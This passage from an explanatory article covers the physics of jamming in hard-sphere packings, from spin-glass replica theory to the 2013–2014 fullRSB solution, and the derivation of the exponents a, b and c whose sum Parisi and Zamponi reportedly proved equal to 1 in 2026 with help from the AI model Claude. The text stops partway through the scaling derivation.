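# The jamming identity a + b = 1 that Parisi and Zamponi could not prove until 2026

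## Jamming and the question left open in 2014

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid when squeezed. Grains poured into a container jam, and so do the droplets in mayonnaise. Arceri, Corwin and O'Hern (2022), in *The Jamming Transition and the Marginally Stable Solid*, date the first academic study to 1727, when the clergyman Stephen Hales compressed dried peas in an iron pot and examined the contacts between them. A theory that starts from the particles themselves came much later. In 2013 and 2014, the physicists Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three co-authors solved one for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the problem can be solved exactly. Near jamming, their solution depends on three numbers, a, b and c. They found that a and b added up to 1 to every digit they could compute, but they could not show why. Parisi, who shared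 the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Zamponi gave a proof in June 2026, obtained with the AI model Claude.

### Spheres in a box

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi suggests picturing a box of weightless, frictionless tennis balls. When there are only a few, each one flies around and bounces off the others like a molecule in a gas. Adding more balls, or inflating the ones already there, reduces the free space until, at some density, every ball is wedged between its neighbours and none can move.

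Theorists replace the tennis balls with hard spheres, idealised balls of diameter σ that never overlap and exert force only on contact. Temperature hardly matters for them, since heating only speeds up the same motions. Their behaviour depends mainly on the packing fraction, the share of the box's volume that they fill. As it rises, the spheres collide more often, which raises the pressure. The usual measure is the reduced pressure p, the pressure divided by that of an ideal gas at the same density and temperature. The reduced pressure becomes infinite at jamming.

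Soft spheres can also reach the jamming point, but from higher density. Because they can press into one another slightly, they can be compressed beyond jamming and then decompressed until the pressure reaches zero, when the spheres are about to lose contact. *Glasses and aging* (2020), a review of the statistical mechanics of glasses, notes that the configurations available to hard and soft spheres are identical at jamming.

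A jammed packing in this sense is disordered, unlike a crystal. Spheres given enough time can settle into a regular lattice, which is also rigid, but fast compression locks them in place before they can do so. The resulting arrangement depends on the history of the packing. *Glass and Jamming Transitions* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2016), a review by the five researchers who developed the infinite-dimensional theory, points out that the density at jamming changes with the method of preparation and that no two compressions end in the same arrangement. However, certain statistics of the packing near jamming come out the same every time, and the theory is about these.

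Jamming is distinct from the glass transition, which happens earlier in the compression. As a fluid of spheres gets denser, it flows more slowly until, on any timescale we can observe, each sphere stays inside the cage formed by its neighbours. The fluid is now a glass, but the spheres still rattle in their cages, the pressure is finite, and the glass can be compressed further. Jamming is the point where this compression ends because the cages have shrunk to nothing. In their review, Charbonneau and colleagues recall that only a few years earlier, many in the field did not appreciate that these were two separate transitions.

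### Power laws and the three physical exponents

Close to jamming, several measurable quantities follow power laws, which have the form y = A·x^k, where A and k are constants. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^k, whatever the value of x. Plotted on logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line of slope k. When such a law holds close to a transition, physicists call k a critical exponent. They usually care more about k than about A because k is often the same in different systems, while A tends to vary. The formulas below use ~ to leave out A.

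One exponent describes small gaps. In a jammed packing many pairs of spheres touch, and many others very nearly do. The function g(r) keeps track of them: it is the density of sphere centres at distance r from the centre of a given sphere, divided by the average density in the box. Just outside contact, at jamming,

g(r) ~ (r − σ)^(−α).

Because the exponent is negative, g(r) grows without limit as the gap r − σ goes to zero, so near-contacts are common. The number of neighbours with a gap smaller than a small h scales as h^(1−α). With α at about 0.41, halving h leaves two-thirds of them, whereas evenly spread gaps would leave half.

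The spheres that do touch push on each other, some strongly and some barely at all. If f is the force at a contact divided by the average force, its distribution at small f is

P(f) ~ f^θ,

with θ at about 0.42. This function goes to zero as f does, so very weak contacts exist but are scarce. Lower the threshold for "weak" by a factor of ten and about 26 times fewer contacts fall below it. If P(f) were level near zero, the drop would be tenfold.

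The third exponent belongs to the approach to jamming, when the spheres still have some room. Let Δ be the mean squared distance that a sphere covers inside its cage over a long time. As the pressure rises,

Δ ~ p^(−κ),

with κ at about 1.42. A crystal makes a useful comparison here. Its gaps shrink as 1/p, the excursions of the spheres shrink along with them, and Δ, being a square, falls as p^(−2). For an ordinary glass, far enough from jamming to lack its peculiarities, Charbonneau and colleagues give p^(−1). So a tenfold rise in pressure divides Δ by 100 in the crystal and by 10 in the ordinary glass, but by about 26 near jamming. A value of κ below 2 means that spheres close to jamming wander further than the gaps around them would suggest. They can do so because large groups of them move together.

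### Counting contacts

How many contacts does a rigid packing need? The answer goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1864 and takes nothing more than counting. In d dimensions, N spheres have dN coordinates, which is to say dN independent ways to move, or degrees of freedom. A contact takes one of them away, because it fixes the distance between two centres. To take all of them away, the packing needs at least dN contacts. Each contact belongs to two spheres, so if a sphere has z contacts on average, the packing has Nz/2 of them. The requirement Nz/2 ≥ dN then gives

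z ≥ 2d.

The positions of 100 discs on a table are described by 200 coordinates, two for each disc, so it takes 200 contacts to fix the arrangement. Each contact joins two discs, so each disc has four contacts on average. In three dimensions, 100 balls have 300 coordinates and need 300 contacts, which gives each ball an average of six.

The contact count needs two small corrections for real packings. First, some spheres sit loose in holes of the network and carry no force. Physicists call them rattlers and leave them out of the count. If three of the 100 discs rattle, the remaining 97 need 194 contacts. Second, the edges of the box affect the required number. For instance, in a simulation where each side of the box joins up with the opposite side, the whole packing can slide along without changing any contacts, and the required number shifts by a few. In a large packing, this makes no difference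 to the average.

Maxwell's count gives a minimum, and a jammed packing could in principle have more contacts. Disordered packings of hard spheres have only the minimum, an average of 2d per sphere, and are called isostatic. A rough argument makes this plausible. Each contact adds an equation, because the two centres must lie exactly σ apart, and dN coordinates cannot in general satisfy many more than dN equations at once. A crystal can exceed the minimum because of its symmetry, which a disordered packing lacks. In the densest stacking of oranges, for example, each one touches twelve others, double the minimum. *Glasses and aging* describes how the number of contacts per sphere stays at zero as hard spheres are compressed, then jumps to 2d at jamming.

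### Two kinds of marginal stability

An isostatic packing has mechanical marginal stability, meaning that its network of contacts is only just able to resist collapse. If one of the 200 contacts between the discs breaks, 199 constraints remain for 200 coordinates, so one motion becomes free. This motion usually extends well beyond the broken contact. Arceri and colleagues describe the soft modes of jammed solids, the motions that meet almost no resistance, as spread out over a large fraction of the particles, and breaking one contact can destabilise the whole system. According to *Critical energy landscape of linear soft spheres* (2020), mechanical marginal stability implies power laws for small gaps and weak forces, and a definite relation between their exponents.

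The infinite-dimensional theory has its own form of marginal stability, which looks quite different. The theory uses the replica method, which studies a disordered system through several coupled copies. It describes them with a table of the distances between copies, and the correct table is the one that makes a certain entropy stationary. Near jamming, this table has full replica symmetry breaking (fullRSB), in which the copies fall into groups, the groups into smaller groups, and so on in a continuous hierarchy.

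To test whether such a solution is stable, theorists change the table slightly in every possible direction and compute how the entropy curves. A stable solution is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, where every direction leads uphill (though the signs need some care for an entropy). The fullRSB solution has phase-space marginal stability, which means that one of the curvatures, an eigenvalue called the replicon, is exactly zero, as if the bowl were flat in one direction.

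Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, stress that the two notions are conceptually distinct. One concerns a solution of the replica equations, and the other concerns a network of forces between spheres. The definitions do not link a flat direction in a table of distances between imaginary copies to a pile of balls that would collapse if it lost one contact. The two notions can be compared because both lead to statements about α, θ and κ.

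### What the 2014 paper left unproved

Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2013) presented the fullRSB solution in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III*. They derived from their equations that jammed packings are isostatic at every density. They also computed α, θ and κ, using three other exponents that directly describe the solution rather than the packing.

Roughly, the solution contains a distribution over a gap variable h. Negative h corresponds to touching spheres and positive h to separated ones. A second variable, y, grows in step with the pressure. As y increases, the part of the distribution for touching spheres narrows towards h = 0, with a width that goes as y^(−c). Between it and the part for separated spheres lies an even narrower strip, the matching region, where the two have to join. Its width goes as y^(−b), and the height of the distribution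 inside it goes as y^a. The physical exponents follow from these:

α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c), κ = 1 + c.

The theory gives three conditions for the three unknown numbers a, b and c. First, the terms of the equations in the matching region balance only if b = (1 + c)/2. Second, for any given c, the distribution in that region joins up properly on both sides only for a particular a. Third, an integral condition from the vanishing replicon fixes c. A computer can then solve for all three numbers.

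None of these conditions obviously implies anything about the sum of a and b, but the computed values, 0.29213 and 0.70787, add up to 1. In Section IX of the paper, right below the list of exponents, Charbonneau and colleagues remark that "within our error we find that a = 1 − b", where the error was at most one unit in the last digit. In their conclusions they call a + b = 1 a relation that they "were not able to prove".

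The open problem was therefore to show, from the equations alone, that a + b equals 1 exactly at the value of c fixed by the integral condition. Since b = (1 + c)/2, this is equivalent to showing that a + c/2 = 1/2. At other values of c, the equations for the matching region still have a solution, with its own value of a, but a + b is generally not 1. Any proof must therefore use the integral condition as well as the equations for the matching region. The identity does not determine c, so even with a proof, the value 0.41574 has to be computed numerically.

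If a + b = 1, all three physical exponents depend on c alone: α = (1 − c)/(1 + c), θ = (3c − 1)/(1 − c) and κ = 1 + c. Eliminating c leaves two relations between quantities that can be measured in a packing. The physicist Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had derived the same two relations from mechanical marginal stability, without replicas. The sum therefore determines whether the two kinds of marginal stability agree about the exponents. It was already known to equal 1 to five decimal places, but if it were 1.000001, they would disagree, and at least one of the two lines of argument would contain a mistake or a false assumption. More digits could make this less likely, but they could not rule it out or explain the agreement. *Low temperature amorphous solids* (2022) reports that the exponents for gaps, forces and cages also control the sizes of avalanches in disturbed packings and the way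 a hard-sphere glass stiffens against shear close to jamming.

The five authors circulated the first version of their paper in October 2013, and the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published it in October 2014, so the problem is usually dated to 2014. The proof by Parisi and Zamponi appeared as a preprint on 2 June 2026 and in the same journal on 1 July. The question was therefore open for a little under thirteen years from the first version, or under twelve from publication. Some press reports described the problem as older than it was. Live Science, for example, used the headline *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*, though the article itself correctly speaks of a decade. The journal's publisher, SISSA Medialab, lists both "decade-old" and "decades-old" headlines in its press review.

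## How research on spin glasses led to the question

The equations that contain a, b and c come from a theory of magnets. Between 1979 and 1983, Parisi solved a model of the spin glass, a type of disordered magnet. Physicists took another thirty years to apply the full method to packed spheres. For most of that time they used a simplified version, which fails near jamming.

### The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

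A typical spin glass is a piece of copper with a few manganese atoms scattered through it at random. Each manganese atom has a spin, which acts like a tiny compass needle. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite directions, depending on the distance between the atoms. The atoms don't move, so each pair's lower-energy arrangement stays the same. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder.

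In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified model. It has N spins, each equal to +1 or −1, and every pair has a coupling J_ij drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The energy is a sum over all pairs:

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j.

A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins, but no arrangement can satisfy all the couplings. For example, if the couplings favour equal spins for the pairs 1-2 and 2-3 but opposite spins for the pair 1-3, every arrangement of the three spins violates at least one coupling. A large system therefore has a great many arrangements that are about equally good, and they can be very different from one another.

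The average properties of the model follow from log Z, averaged over the couplings. Here Z is the partition function, a sum over all arrangements in which each one counts according to how likely it is at the given temperature. Averaging a logarithm is hard. The replica method avoids it with the identity

log Z = lim (Z^n − 1)/n as n → 0.

For example, with Z = 5 and n = 0.01 the right-hand side is 1.62, while log 5 is 1.61. When n is a whole number, Z^n is the partition function of n copies of the system, called replicas, which all have the same couplings. The average of Z^n is then manageable. Theorists calculate it for whole n and then continue the resulting formula down to n = 0, a step that has no general justification.

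Averaging removes the couplings from the formula. It leaves the replicas coupled to each other, because they all had the same J_ij. What matters now is how similar they are, and the measure of this is the overlap,

q_ab = (1/N) Σ s_i^a s_i^b.

Two identical replicas have overlap 1, and two that agree on half of their spins have overlap 0. If two replicas agree on eight spins out of ten, their overlap is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The overlaps fill an n × n table, which corresponds to the table of distances for spheres. Theorists find the correct table in the same way.

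### How Parisi broke the symmetry between replicas

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, since the replicas are identical. At zero temperature this gave an entropy of −0.16 per spin, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements, and there is always at least one. In 1978, Jairton de Almeida and David Thouless showed that this symmetric table of overlaps is unstable at low temperature, because its replicon has the wrong sign.

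Parisi's answer was to let the replicas fall into groups. With eight replicas, the overlaps of replica 1 with the other seven could look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Table | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1RSB | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2RSB | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

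In the 1RSB table, replicas 1 to 4 form one group and replicas 5 to 8 another. The 2RSB table also splits each group into pairs, so that replica 1 is closest to replica 2. One level of grouping raised the zero-temperature entropy from −0.16 to −0.01, and more levels brought it closer to zero. Parisi then let the number of levels go to infinity, which is called fullRSB.

With eight replicas, the splitting stops at pairs. But the calculation takes n to 0, and the group sizes become numbers between 0 and 1. Another size always fits between any two of these, so the splitting can go on forever. The table then becomes a function q(x), with x running from 0 to 1. For a finite number of levels, q(x) is a staircase; for fullRSB, part of it rises continuously.

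In 1983, Parisi found what q(x) means physically. If we draw two arrangements of the same spin glass at random, their overlap varies from one draw to the next, even when the system is huge. The variable x is the probability that the overlap is at most q. So the groups of imaginary replicas reflect something real, namely that the states of the spin glass form a family tree, with close relatives and distant ones. (Mathematicians have since proved Parisi's formula for the free energy of this model.)

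### From frozen couplings to identical spheres

A box of identical hard spheres has no quenched disorder. The rule against overlapping is the same for every pair, so there are no random couplings to average over. The disorder is in the spheres' positions and arises from their motion.

In the late 1980s, Theodore Kirkpatrick, Devarajan Thirumalai and Peter Wolynes conjectured that ordinary glasses behave like certain mean-field spin-glass models, in which every spin interacts with every other. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014) divides such models into two broad classes. In the first, which 1RSB describes, each glass state is a separate basin with a smooth bottom and high walls. The second, which includes the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, has basins within basins and requires fullRSB. Kirkpatrick, Thirumalai and Wolynes placed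 glasses in the first class, partly because motion in those models slows down in the same two steps as in real liquids near the glass transition. Kirkpatrick and Wolynes also found in 1987 that hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions fit this description.

To use replicas for spheres, theorists still needed a substitute for the random couplings. Silvio Franz and Parisi used a typical configuration of the liquid, which is random and can be held fixed while a second copy moves. They computed the free energy of the second copy as a function of its distance from the fixed one. This function is called the Franz-Parisi potential. In an ordinary liquid it has a single minimum, at large distance, because the second copy moves far from the first. In a glass it has another minimum at short distance, where the particles of the second copy stay in the same cages as those of the first.

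In 1995, Rémi Monasson proposed a construction that simplifies the calculations. It couples m copies of the system to the same weak random field, which pulls them all into the same glass state. Averaging over the field leaves the copies coupled to each other, and the field can then go to zero. The field also excludes the crystal from the calculation, as Kurchan, Parisi and Zamponi point out in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension I* (2012).

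The number m determines which glass states dominate. If a state contains W configurations, a single copy gives it a weight of W, while m copies in the same state give it a weight of W^m. Suppose a system has 100 small states of 10 configurations each and one large state of 10,000. For m = 1, the small states have a total weight of 1,000 and the large one has a weight of 10,000, so the large one dominates. For m = 1/2, the small states dominate, with a total weight of about 316 against 100 for the large one. Lowering m below 1 gives more relative weight to small states, in which the spheres have little room. In the sphere theory, m = 1 describes the liquid, the pressure of the glass grows as 1/m, and m = 0 corresponds to jamming.

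The names of the tables shift slightly here. Because all m copies are in one glass state, they correspond to a single group of the spin-glass table. Theorists therefore speak of 1RSB when all m copies are equally far apart, and of 2RSB when the copies form groups inside the state. The sphere theory also uses distances instead of overlaps, so the closest copies have the smallest entries. For four copies, with invented distances:

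```
    1RSB            2RSB

  0 3 3 3         0 1 3 3
  3 0 3 3         1 0 3 3
  3 3 0 3         3 3 0 1
  3 3 3 0         3 3 1 0
```

FullRSB again turns the table into a function, Δ(x), which decreases as x grows.

### The one-step theory of spheres, 2005 to 2010

In the late 1990s, Marc Mézard and Parisi used coupled copies to calculate the properties of glasses made of soft particles. They treated each particle as if springs held it in place. This does not work for hard spheres, which exert no force on each other until they collide.

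Parisi and Zamponi solved this problem in 2005 in *The ideal glass transition of Hard Spheres*. They assumed 1RSB and expanded the free energy in the size of the cages. The function g(r) is zero for r below σ and jumps to a positive value at contact. Parisi and Zamponi showed that this jump provides the leading correction for small cages, so they could ignore the details of g(r) at larger r. In three dimensions, they found that random close packing, the densest disordered arrangement, has a density between 0.64 and 0.67, depending on the formula they used for the liquid. They also found an average of six contacts per sphere. Both results agreed well with simulations.

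Parisi and Zamponi reviewed the theory at length in *Mean field theory of hard sphere glasses and jamming* (2008). They reported successful comparisons with simulations in two to six dimensions but warned that many weak points remained. *Microscopic theory of the jamming transition of harmonic spheres* (2011) combined their scheme with Mézard and Parisi's to describe soft spheres on both sides of jamming.

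In three dimensions, all of these calculations relied on approximations for the liquid. If a prediction turned out wrong, it was hard to tell whether the approximation or 1RSB was at fault. In infinitely many dimensions, the approximations are unnecessary.

### Why infinitely many dimensions help

Part I of the exact theory, published by Kurchan, Parisi and Zamponi in 2012, uses three spheres to explain why high dimension makes the problem solvable. Suppose sphere A touches B, and B touches C. In three dimensions, a quarter of the positions where C could touch B would make it touch or overlap A as well. In 100 dimensions, this fraction is below one in ten million. The entropy of a fluid is normally an infinite series, with terms for pairs of spheres, triples and so on. The terms beyond pairs involve such coincidences, so they become negligible as d grows, leaving the entropy of an ideal gas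 plus a correction for pairs.

Even with this simplification, the earlier work had assumed that the position of a sphere in its cage follows a bell curve, and simulations showed that it does not. In part I, Kurchan and colleagues did the calculation without the assumption and found the same free energy. The result depends only on the distances between the copies, not on their overall position or orientation. Three copies of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions have 3,000 coordinates but only three mutual distances. When d is very large, only the most likely values of those distances matter, and the bell curve gives these correctly even though the cage has a different shape.

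This made the entropy exact for 1RSB tables. It did not show that 1RSB was the right choice.

### Where 1RSB went wrong

*Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension II* (Kurchan, Parisi and colleagues, 2013) extended the exact formula to any table of distances and listed the ways in which 1RSB fails close to jamming. Pierfrancesco Urbani joined the three researchers who had written part I.

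One failure of 1RSB is its prediction of how the cages shrink as the pressure rises. It gives Δ ~ 1/p, while simulations had shown Δ falling roughly as 1/p^(3/2). If the pressure rises from 10^2 to 10^8, Δ falls by a factor of a million according to 1RSB and by a factor of a billion with the power 3/2, a difference that no choice of constants can remove.

The 1RSB solution also predicts the wrong number of contacts between spheres. In high dimension d, the packing fraction φ of disordered packings becomes tiny, so the theory uses a scaled density, φ̂ = 2^d φ/d. The 1RSB solution gives jammed packings for φ̂ from 6.26 up to about log d, but only the densest have 2d contacts per sphere. The others have more, which disagrees with simulations.

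The 1RSB solution is also internally inconsistent. The pressure depends on how often spheres collide, so one can calculate it from the density of neighbours at contact as well as from the entropy. The two results should agree exactly, but near jamming they differ by a factor of 1/(1 − 2/φ̂), which is almost 1.5 at the lowest jamming density.

Finally, 1RSB does not predict the power laws for small gaps and weak forces. In infinite dimension, it gives a g(r) that is flat just outside the contact peak, where simulations show a steep rise towards contact. It also gives a force distribution that stays above zero as the force goes to zero, so very weak contacts are not scarce.

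Charbonneau and colleagues showed in part III that any finite number of levels gives the same wrong exponents as one level, and that only an infinite number can change them. With finitely many levels, the distance between the closest copies is m times a quantity that stays finite as m goes to zero. Since m is proportional to 1/p, this gives Δ ~ 1/p. The force distribution also remains above zero at zero force.

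### The Gardner transition

In 1985, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied a spin-glass model in which the spins interact in groups of three or more. When she cooled it, the model first formed separate states of the 1RSB kind, as expected. On further cooling, it went through a second transition, where each state broke up into a hierarchy of smaller states like that of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. The original states stayed separate from each other.

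The 2014 article on fractal landscapes compares this to a country of lakes between high mountains. While the water is high, a boat can reach any part of its own lake but cannot cross to another. As the water falls, the uneven bottom emerges and each lake turns into a wetland of ponds within ponds. The high water corresponds to a glass at moderate pressure and the low water to a glass near jamming.

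For a long time, few people thought this mattered for real glasses. According to *Gardner Physics in Amorphous Solids and Beyond* (2019), an early suggestion of its relevance went unexplored, and interest returned only slowly from the late 1990s. Hard spheres were the first model of a structural glass without quenched disorder in which theorists explicitly found a Gardner transition.

They found it in part II by testing the stability of the 1RSB table. Kurchan and colleagues computed its replicon for each density and each m. Near the glass transition, 1RSB is stable. As m falls, the replicon reaches zero along a line which, for small m, is approximately

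φ̂ = 1.41/√m, or m = 2/φ̂².

Doubling the density divides the value of m at the transition by four, but this value remains above zero at any finite φ̂. Jamming occurs at m = 0, so a glass must cross the transition before it jams, and the 1RSB solution is always unstable at jamming.

Beyond the line, the m copies are no longer equally far apart. They form groups inside the glass state, which requires at least 2RSB. Within each group the copies are again equally far apart, and the same instability can split them further. In part III, Charbonneau and colleagues expected this splitting to continue without end, as it does in similar spin glasses. When they solved the equations numerically with up to 100 levels, the steps of Δ merged into a smooth curve. The evidence that the solution is fullRSB, with no final level, is therefore partly numerical.

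The Gardner transition also explains why the older theory had worked so well. 1RSB is correct where the glass first forms. The densest jammed packings lie exactly on the Gardner line, at infinite φ̂, which may be why 1RSB gave the right number of contacts for them. But simulations and experiments usually produce much less dense packings, for which 1RSB is unstable.

### What the fullRSB solution delivered

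Part III, with Patrick Charbonneau as a fifth author, contains the equations for any number of levels and for fullRSB. They closely resemble the equations for the kind of model Gardner had studied. Kirkpatrick, Thirumalai and Wolynes had proposed an analogy between glasses and spin glasses, and for spheres in infinitely many dimensions it now extended to the equations.

The spin-glass literature also supplied a way to solve the equations near jamming. Letting m go to zero resembles cooling the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model to zero temperature. The physicist Sergey Pankov had found that the model's fullRSB solution takes a simple scaling form in that limit. Charbonneau and colleagues generalised this approach to spheres, and a, b and c enter at this step.

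The solution corrected the failures of 1RSB. The average number of contacts is dφ̂ times an integral over the distribution for touching spheres. The condition that the replicon is zero fixes this integral at 2/φ̂, so the density cancels:

z = dφ̂ × 2/φ̂ = 2d.

Jammed packings are therefore isostatic at any density. In the 1RSB solution, the replicon is nonzero at jamming, except for the densest packings, and nothing produces this cancellation.

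Weak forces became rare, as they should be. Charbonneau and colleagues connect this to a known property of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Each spin in that model is subject to a net field from all the others. At zero temperature, very few spins have a net field close to zero, because small disturbances could easily flip such spins. Very weak contacts are rare in a packing for much the same reason.

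The fullRSB solution gave all three exponents, α = 0.41269, θ = 0.42311 and κ = 1.41574, without any input from simulations. The value of κ is a little below the 3/2 that earlier work had suggested, and new simulations in three, four, six and eight dimensions fitted the lower value better. Wyart and collaborators could relate the exponents to one another with their mechanical arguments, but could not calculate any of them.

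## Deriving the equations that define a, b and c

The exponents a, b and c come from two functions, written ĵ and P̂. Both depend on the gap between a pair of spheres and on a position in the hierarchy of copies. Near jamming, both take a simple form. Charbonneau and colleagues found this form and used it to reduce the problem to two ordinary differential equations and one integral condition. Parisi and Zamponi started their proof from the same equations.

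### Gaps and levels

The gap variable h is the distance r between two centres, measured from contact and rescaled:

h = d(r − σ)/σ.

The factor d is there because in high dimension the gaps that matter are of order σ/d. The volume within a distance r grows as r^d, which for large d becomes proportional to e^h. In 100 dimensions, a gap of 1% of the diameter corresponds to h = 1, and increasing r from contact by that amount multiplies the volume by 2.7. This growth produces the factors of e^h in the equations below.

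The level y = x/m is a position in the hierarchy, where x is the variable in the distance function Δ(x). It runs from 1 for the largest groups of copies to 1/m for the smallest. If the smallest group that two copies share is at level y, their mean squared distance is Δ(y), in scaled units. The pressure is proportional to 1/m, so the range of y becomes infinite at jamming.

The copies in a group scatter around common reference positions, and h is the gap between the reference positions of two spheres. Hard spheres never overlap, but their reference positions can be closer together than σ, which makes h negative. The spheres themselves must then stay on the far sides of their reference positions, where they press against each other, so a pair with negative h is in contact.

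### Two flow equations and a closure

It helps to begin with a function L(y,h), which the papers write f̂. At the innermost level, it is m times the logarithm of the probability that a pair with reference gap h does not overlap, given that the actual gap fluctuates around h as a bell curve with variance Δ(1/m). For large positive h, an overlap is very unlikely, so L is close to 0. For large negative h, the pair has to fluctuate outwards by at least |h|, and L approaches a parabola, −h²/(2γ). The symbol γ stands for

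γ(y) = yΔ(y) + ∫ Δ(z) dz, with z from y to 1/m,

which at the innermost level is simply Δ/m. If h is ten standard deviations below zero, for instance, the logarithm of the probability is −53, and the parabola alone would give −50. As m goes to zero, the parabola becomes exact.

The energy of a spring is also a parabola, so a pair in contact behaves as if a spring of stiffness 1/γ pushed the two spheres apart with force L' = −h/γ. No such force acts on a separated pair. Since the spheres are perfectly hard, the force reflects how few configurations keep the pair from overlapping, rather than any elasticity.

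At the other levels, L follows from averaging over the scatter of the copies, one level at a time. With infinitely many levels, this becomes a differential equation:

∂L/∂y = (γ̇/2y) [L'' + y(L')²].

A dot means a derivative with respect to y, and a prime a derivative with respect to h. By the definition of γ, the factor γ̇/y is the rate of change of Δ. The first term is therefore ordinary diffusion, with Δ acting as time, and it blurs L over a distance of about √Δ. The second term appears because L is a logarithm. Charbonneau and colleagues point out that the equation is identical to the one for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and that the sphere problem differs only in the condition at the innermost level.

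The next step is to split off the parabola and keep the remainder, ĵ:

L(y,h) = −(h²/2γ) H(−h) + ĵ(y,h),

where H(−h) is 1 for negative h and 0 for positive h. Inserting this into the equation for L cancels the terms in h² and leaves the first flow equation:

∂ĵ/∂y = (γ̇/2y) [ĵ'' − H(−h)/γ − (2yh/γ) H(−h) ĵ' + y(ĵ')²].

At jamming, ĵ is zero at y = ∞, and the equation determines it from there down to y = 1.

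The second function, P̂(y,h), describes how common each reference gap is. Parisi and Zamponi call it a rescaled, weighted probability density. Its flow equation runs the other way, from the outermost level inwards:

∂P̂/∂y = −(γ̇/2y) e^(−h) { [e^h P̂]'' − 2y [e^h P̂ L']' },

starting from P̂(1,h) = exp(L(1,h) − Δ(1)/2). The equation has the form that physicists use for a cloud of drifting particles. The term with two primes spreads the gaps out by diffusion, and the last term moves each gap at a speed proportional to the force L'.

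Both equations contain γ(y), which is itself unknown. The condition that the entropy is stationary supplies the missing equation, or closure:

1/γ(y) = y M(y) − ∫ M(z) dz, with z from 1 to y,

M(y) = (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ (L')² dh.

M is proportional to an average of the squared force over all pairs. The papers write M as κ(y), which is unrelated to the exponent κ. The scaled density φ̂ appears only in M. The three equations form a loop in which γ determines ĵ, γ and ĵ together determine P̂, and all three must reproduce the original γ.

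### Three regions close to jamming

Charbonneau and colleagues did not solve the loop exactly. Guided by numerical results and by Pankov's work, they assumed that at jamming γ follows a power law for large y:

γ(y) ~ γ∞ y^(−c), with c between 0 and 1.

This is the starting point of the scaling ansatz, an assumed form whose consistency one then checks. (Whether it can be made rigorous is a separate matter.) From the definition of γ, it follows that Δ(y) ~ y^(−(1+c)). At a large but finite pressure p, the flow stops at a level y proportional to p, where Δ is the squared size of the cages. So Δ ~ p^(−(1+c)), and the first physical exponent is

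κ = 1 + c.

The power law also determines what happens to the pairs in contact. For negative h, away from zero, the force is −h/γ, and the drift term gives

dh/dy = hγ̇/γ = −ch/y.

The solution is h ~ y^(−c). Since γ shrinks at the same rate, each pair's force −h/γ stays constant while its negative gap closes. The distribution of these pairs narrows as y^(−c), so its height must grow as y^c to keep the number of pairs the same. Charbonneau and colleagues derived this form from the flow equation for large negative h and conjectured that it holds for all negative h.

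For positive h there is no force, and the remaining diffusion, of order √Δ(y), decays to zero. P̂ therefore converges to a fixed function p2(h), which tends to 1 at large h.

A peak that keeps growing now stands next to a curve that stays finite, and the matching region joins the two. The ansatz for P̂ is then as follows, with the last column calculated from the exponents of 2014:

| Region | Range of h | Form of P̂ | When y grows tenfold |
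|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres | h ~ −y^(−c) | y^c p0(h y^c) | 2.6 times narrower and 2.6 times taller |
| Matching region | \|h\| ~ y^(−b) | y^a p1(h y^b) | 5.1 times narrower and 2.0 times taller |
| Separated spheres | h much larger than y^(−b) | p2(h) | unchanged |

The exponents must satisfy a < c < b, since the matching region is narrower than the peak and lower than its top.

### Joining the regions

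Neighbouring regions overlap, and where they do, both forms must describe the same curve. Suppose that p1(t) falls as t^(−α) for large positive t. At the edge next to the separated spheres, the matching form gives

y^a (h y^b)^(−α) = y^(a−bα) h^(−α).

But p2(h) does not depend on y, so the exponent of y must be zero. This gives α = a/b, and p2(h) must rise as h^(−α) towards contact.

On the other side, suppose that p0(z) goes to zero as |z|^θ. The two forms agree if

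y^c |h y^c|^θ = y^a |h y^b|^θ.

Comparing powers of y gives c + cθ = a + bθ, and therefore θ = (c − a)/(b − c).

So far, α and θ are only powers in the functions p2 and p0. To connect them to a packing, Charbonneau and colleagues calculated the pair function g(r) from P̂. For positive gaps at jamming, g(r) is p2, so α is the exponent of small gaps. The function p0 is the distribution of contact forces, as expected, since the force on a pair is proportional to |h|. Hard spheres exert forces only when they collide, and a calculation without motion cannot produce those forces directly. They therefore repeated the calculation for soft spheres, whose force is proportional to their overlap, and obtained the same distribution.

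The functions p0 and p2 depend on the density and on the entire flow from y = 1, so scaling arguments cannot determine them. The function p1 depends on the density and the flow only through an overall factor. All the information about a and b is in the matching region.

### Why b equals (1 + c)/2

The width of the matching region is the gap size at which drift and diffusion have equal effects. While y doubles, drift moves a negative gap by an amount proportional to the gap, and diffusion moves it by about √Δ(y), which scales as y^(−(1+c)/2). Drift is therefore larger far from zero, and diffusion is larger close to it. They are equal when |h| is about y^(−(1+c)/2), so b = (1 + c)/2.

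The flow equation for ĵ gives the same answer more precisely. For large negative h, ĵ no longer varies with h, and the equation reduces to ∂ĵ/∂y = c/(2y²). Its solution, with ĵ = 0 at infinity, is ĵ = −c/(2y). For large positive h, ĵ is zero. This suggests writing

ĵ(y,h) = −(c/2y) J(t), with t = h y^b/√γ∞,

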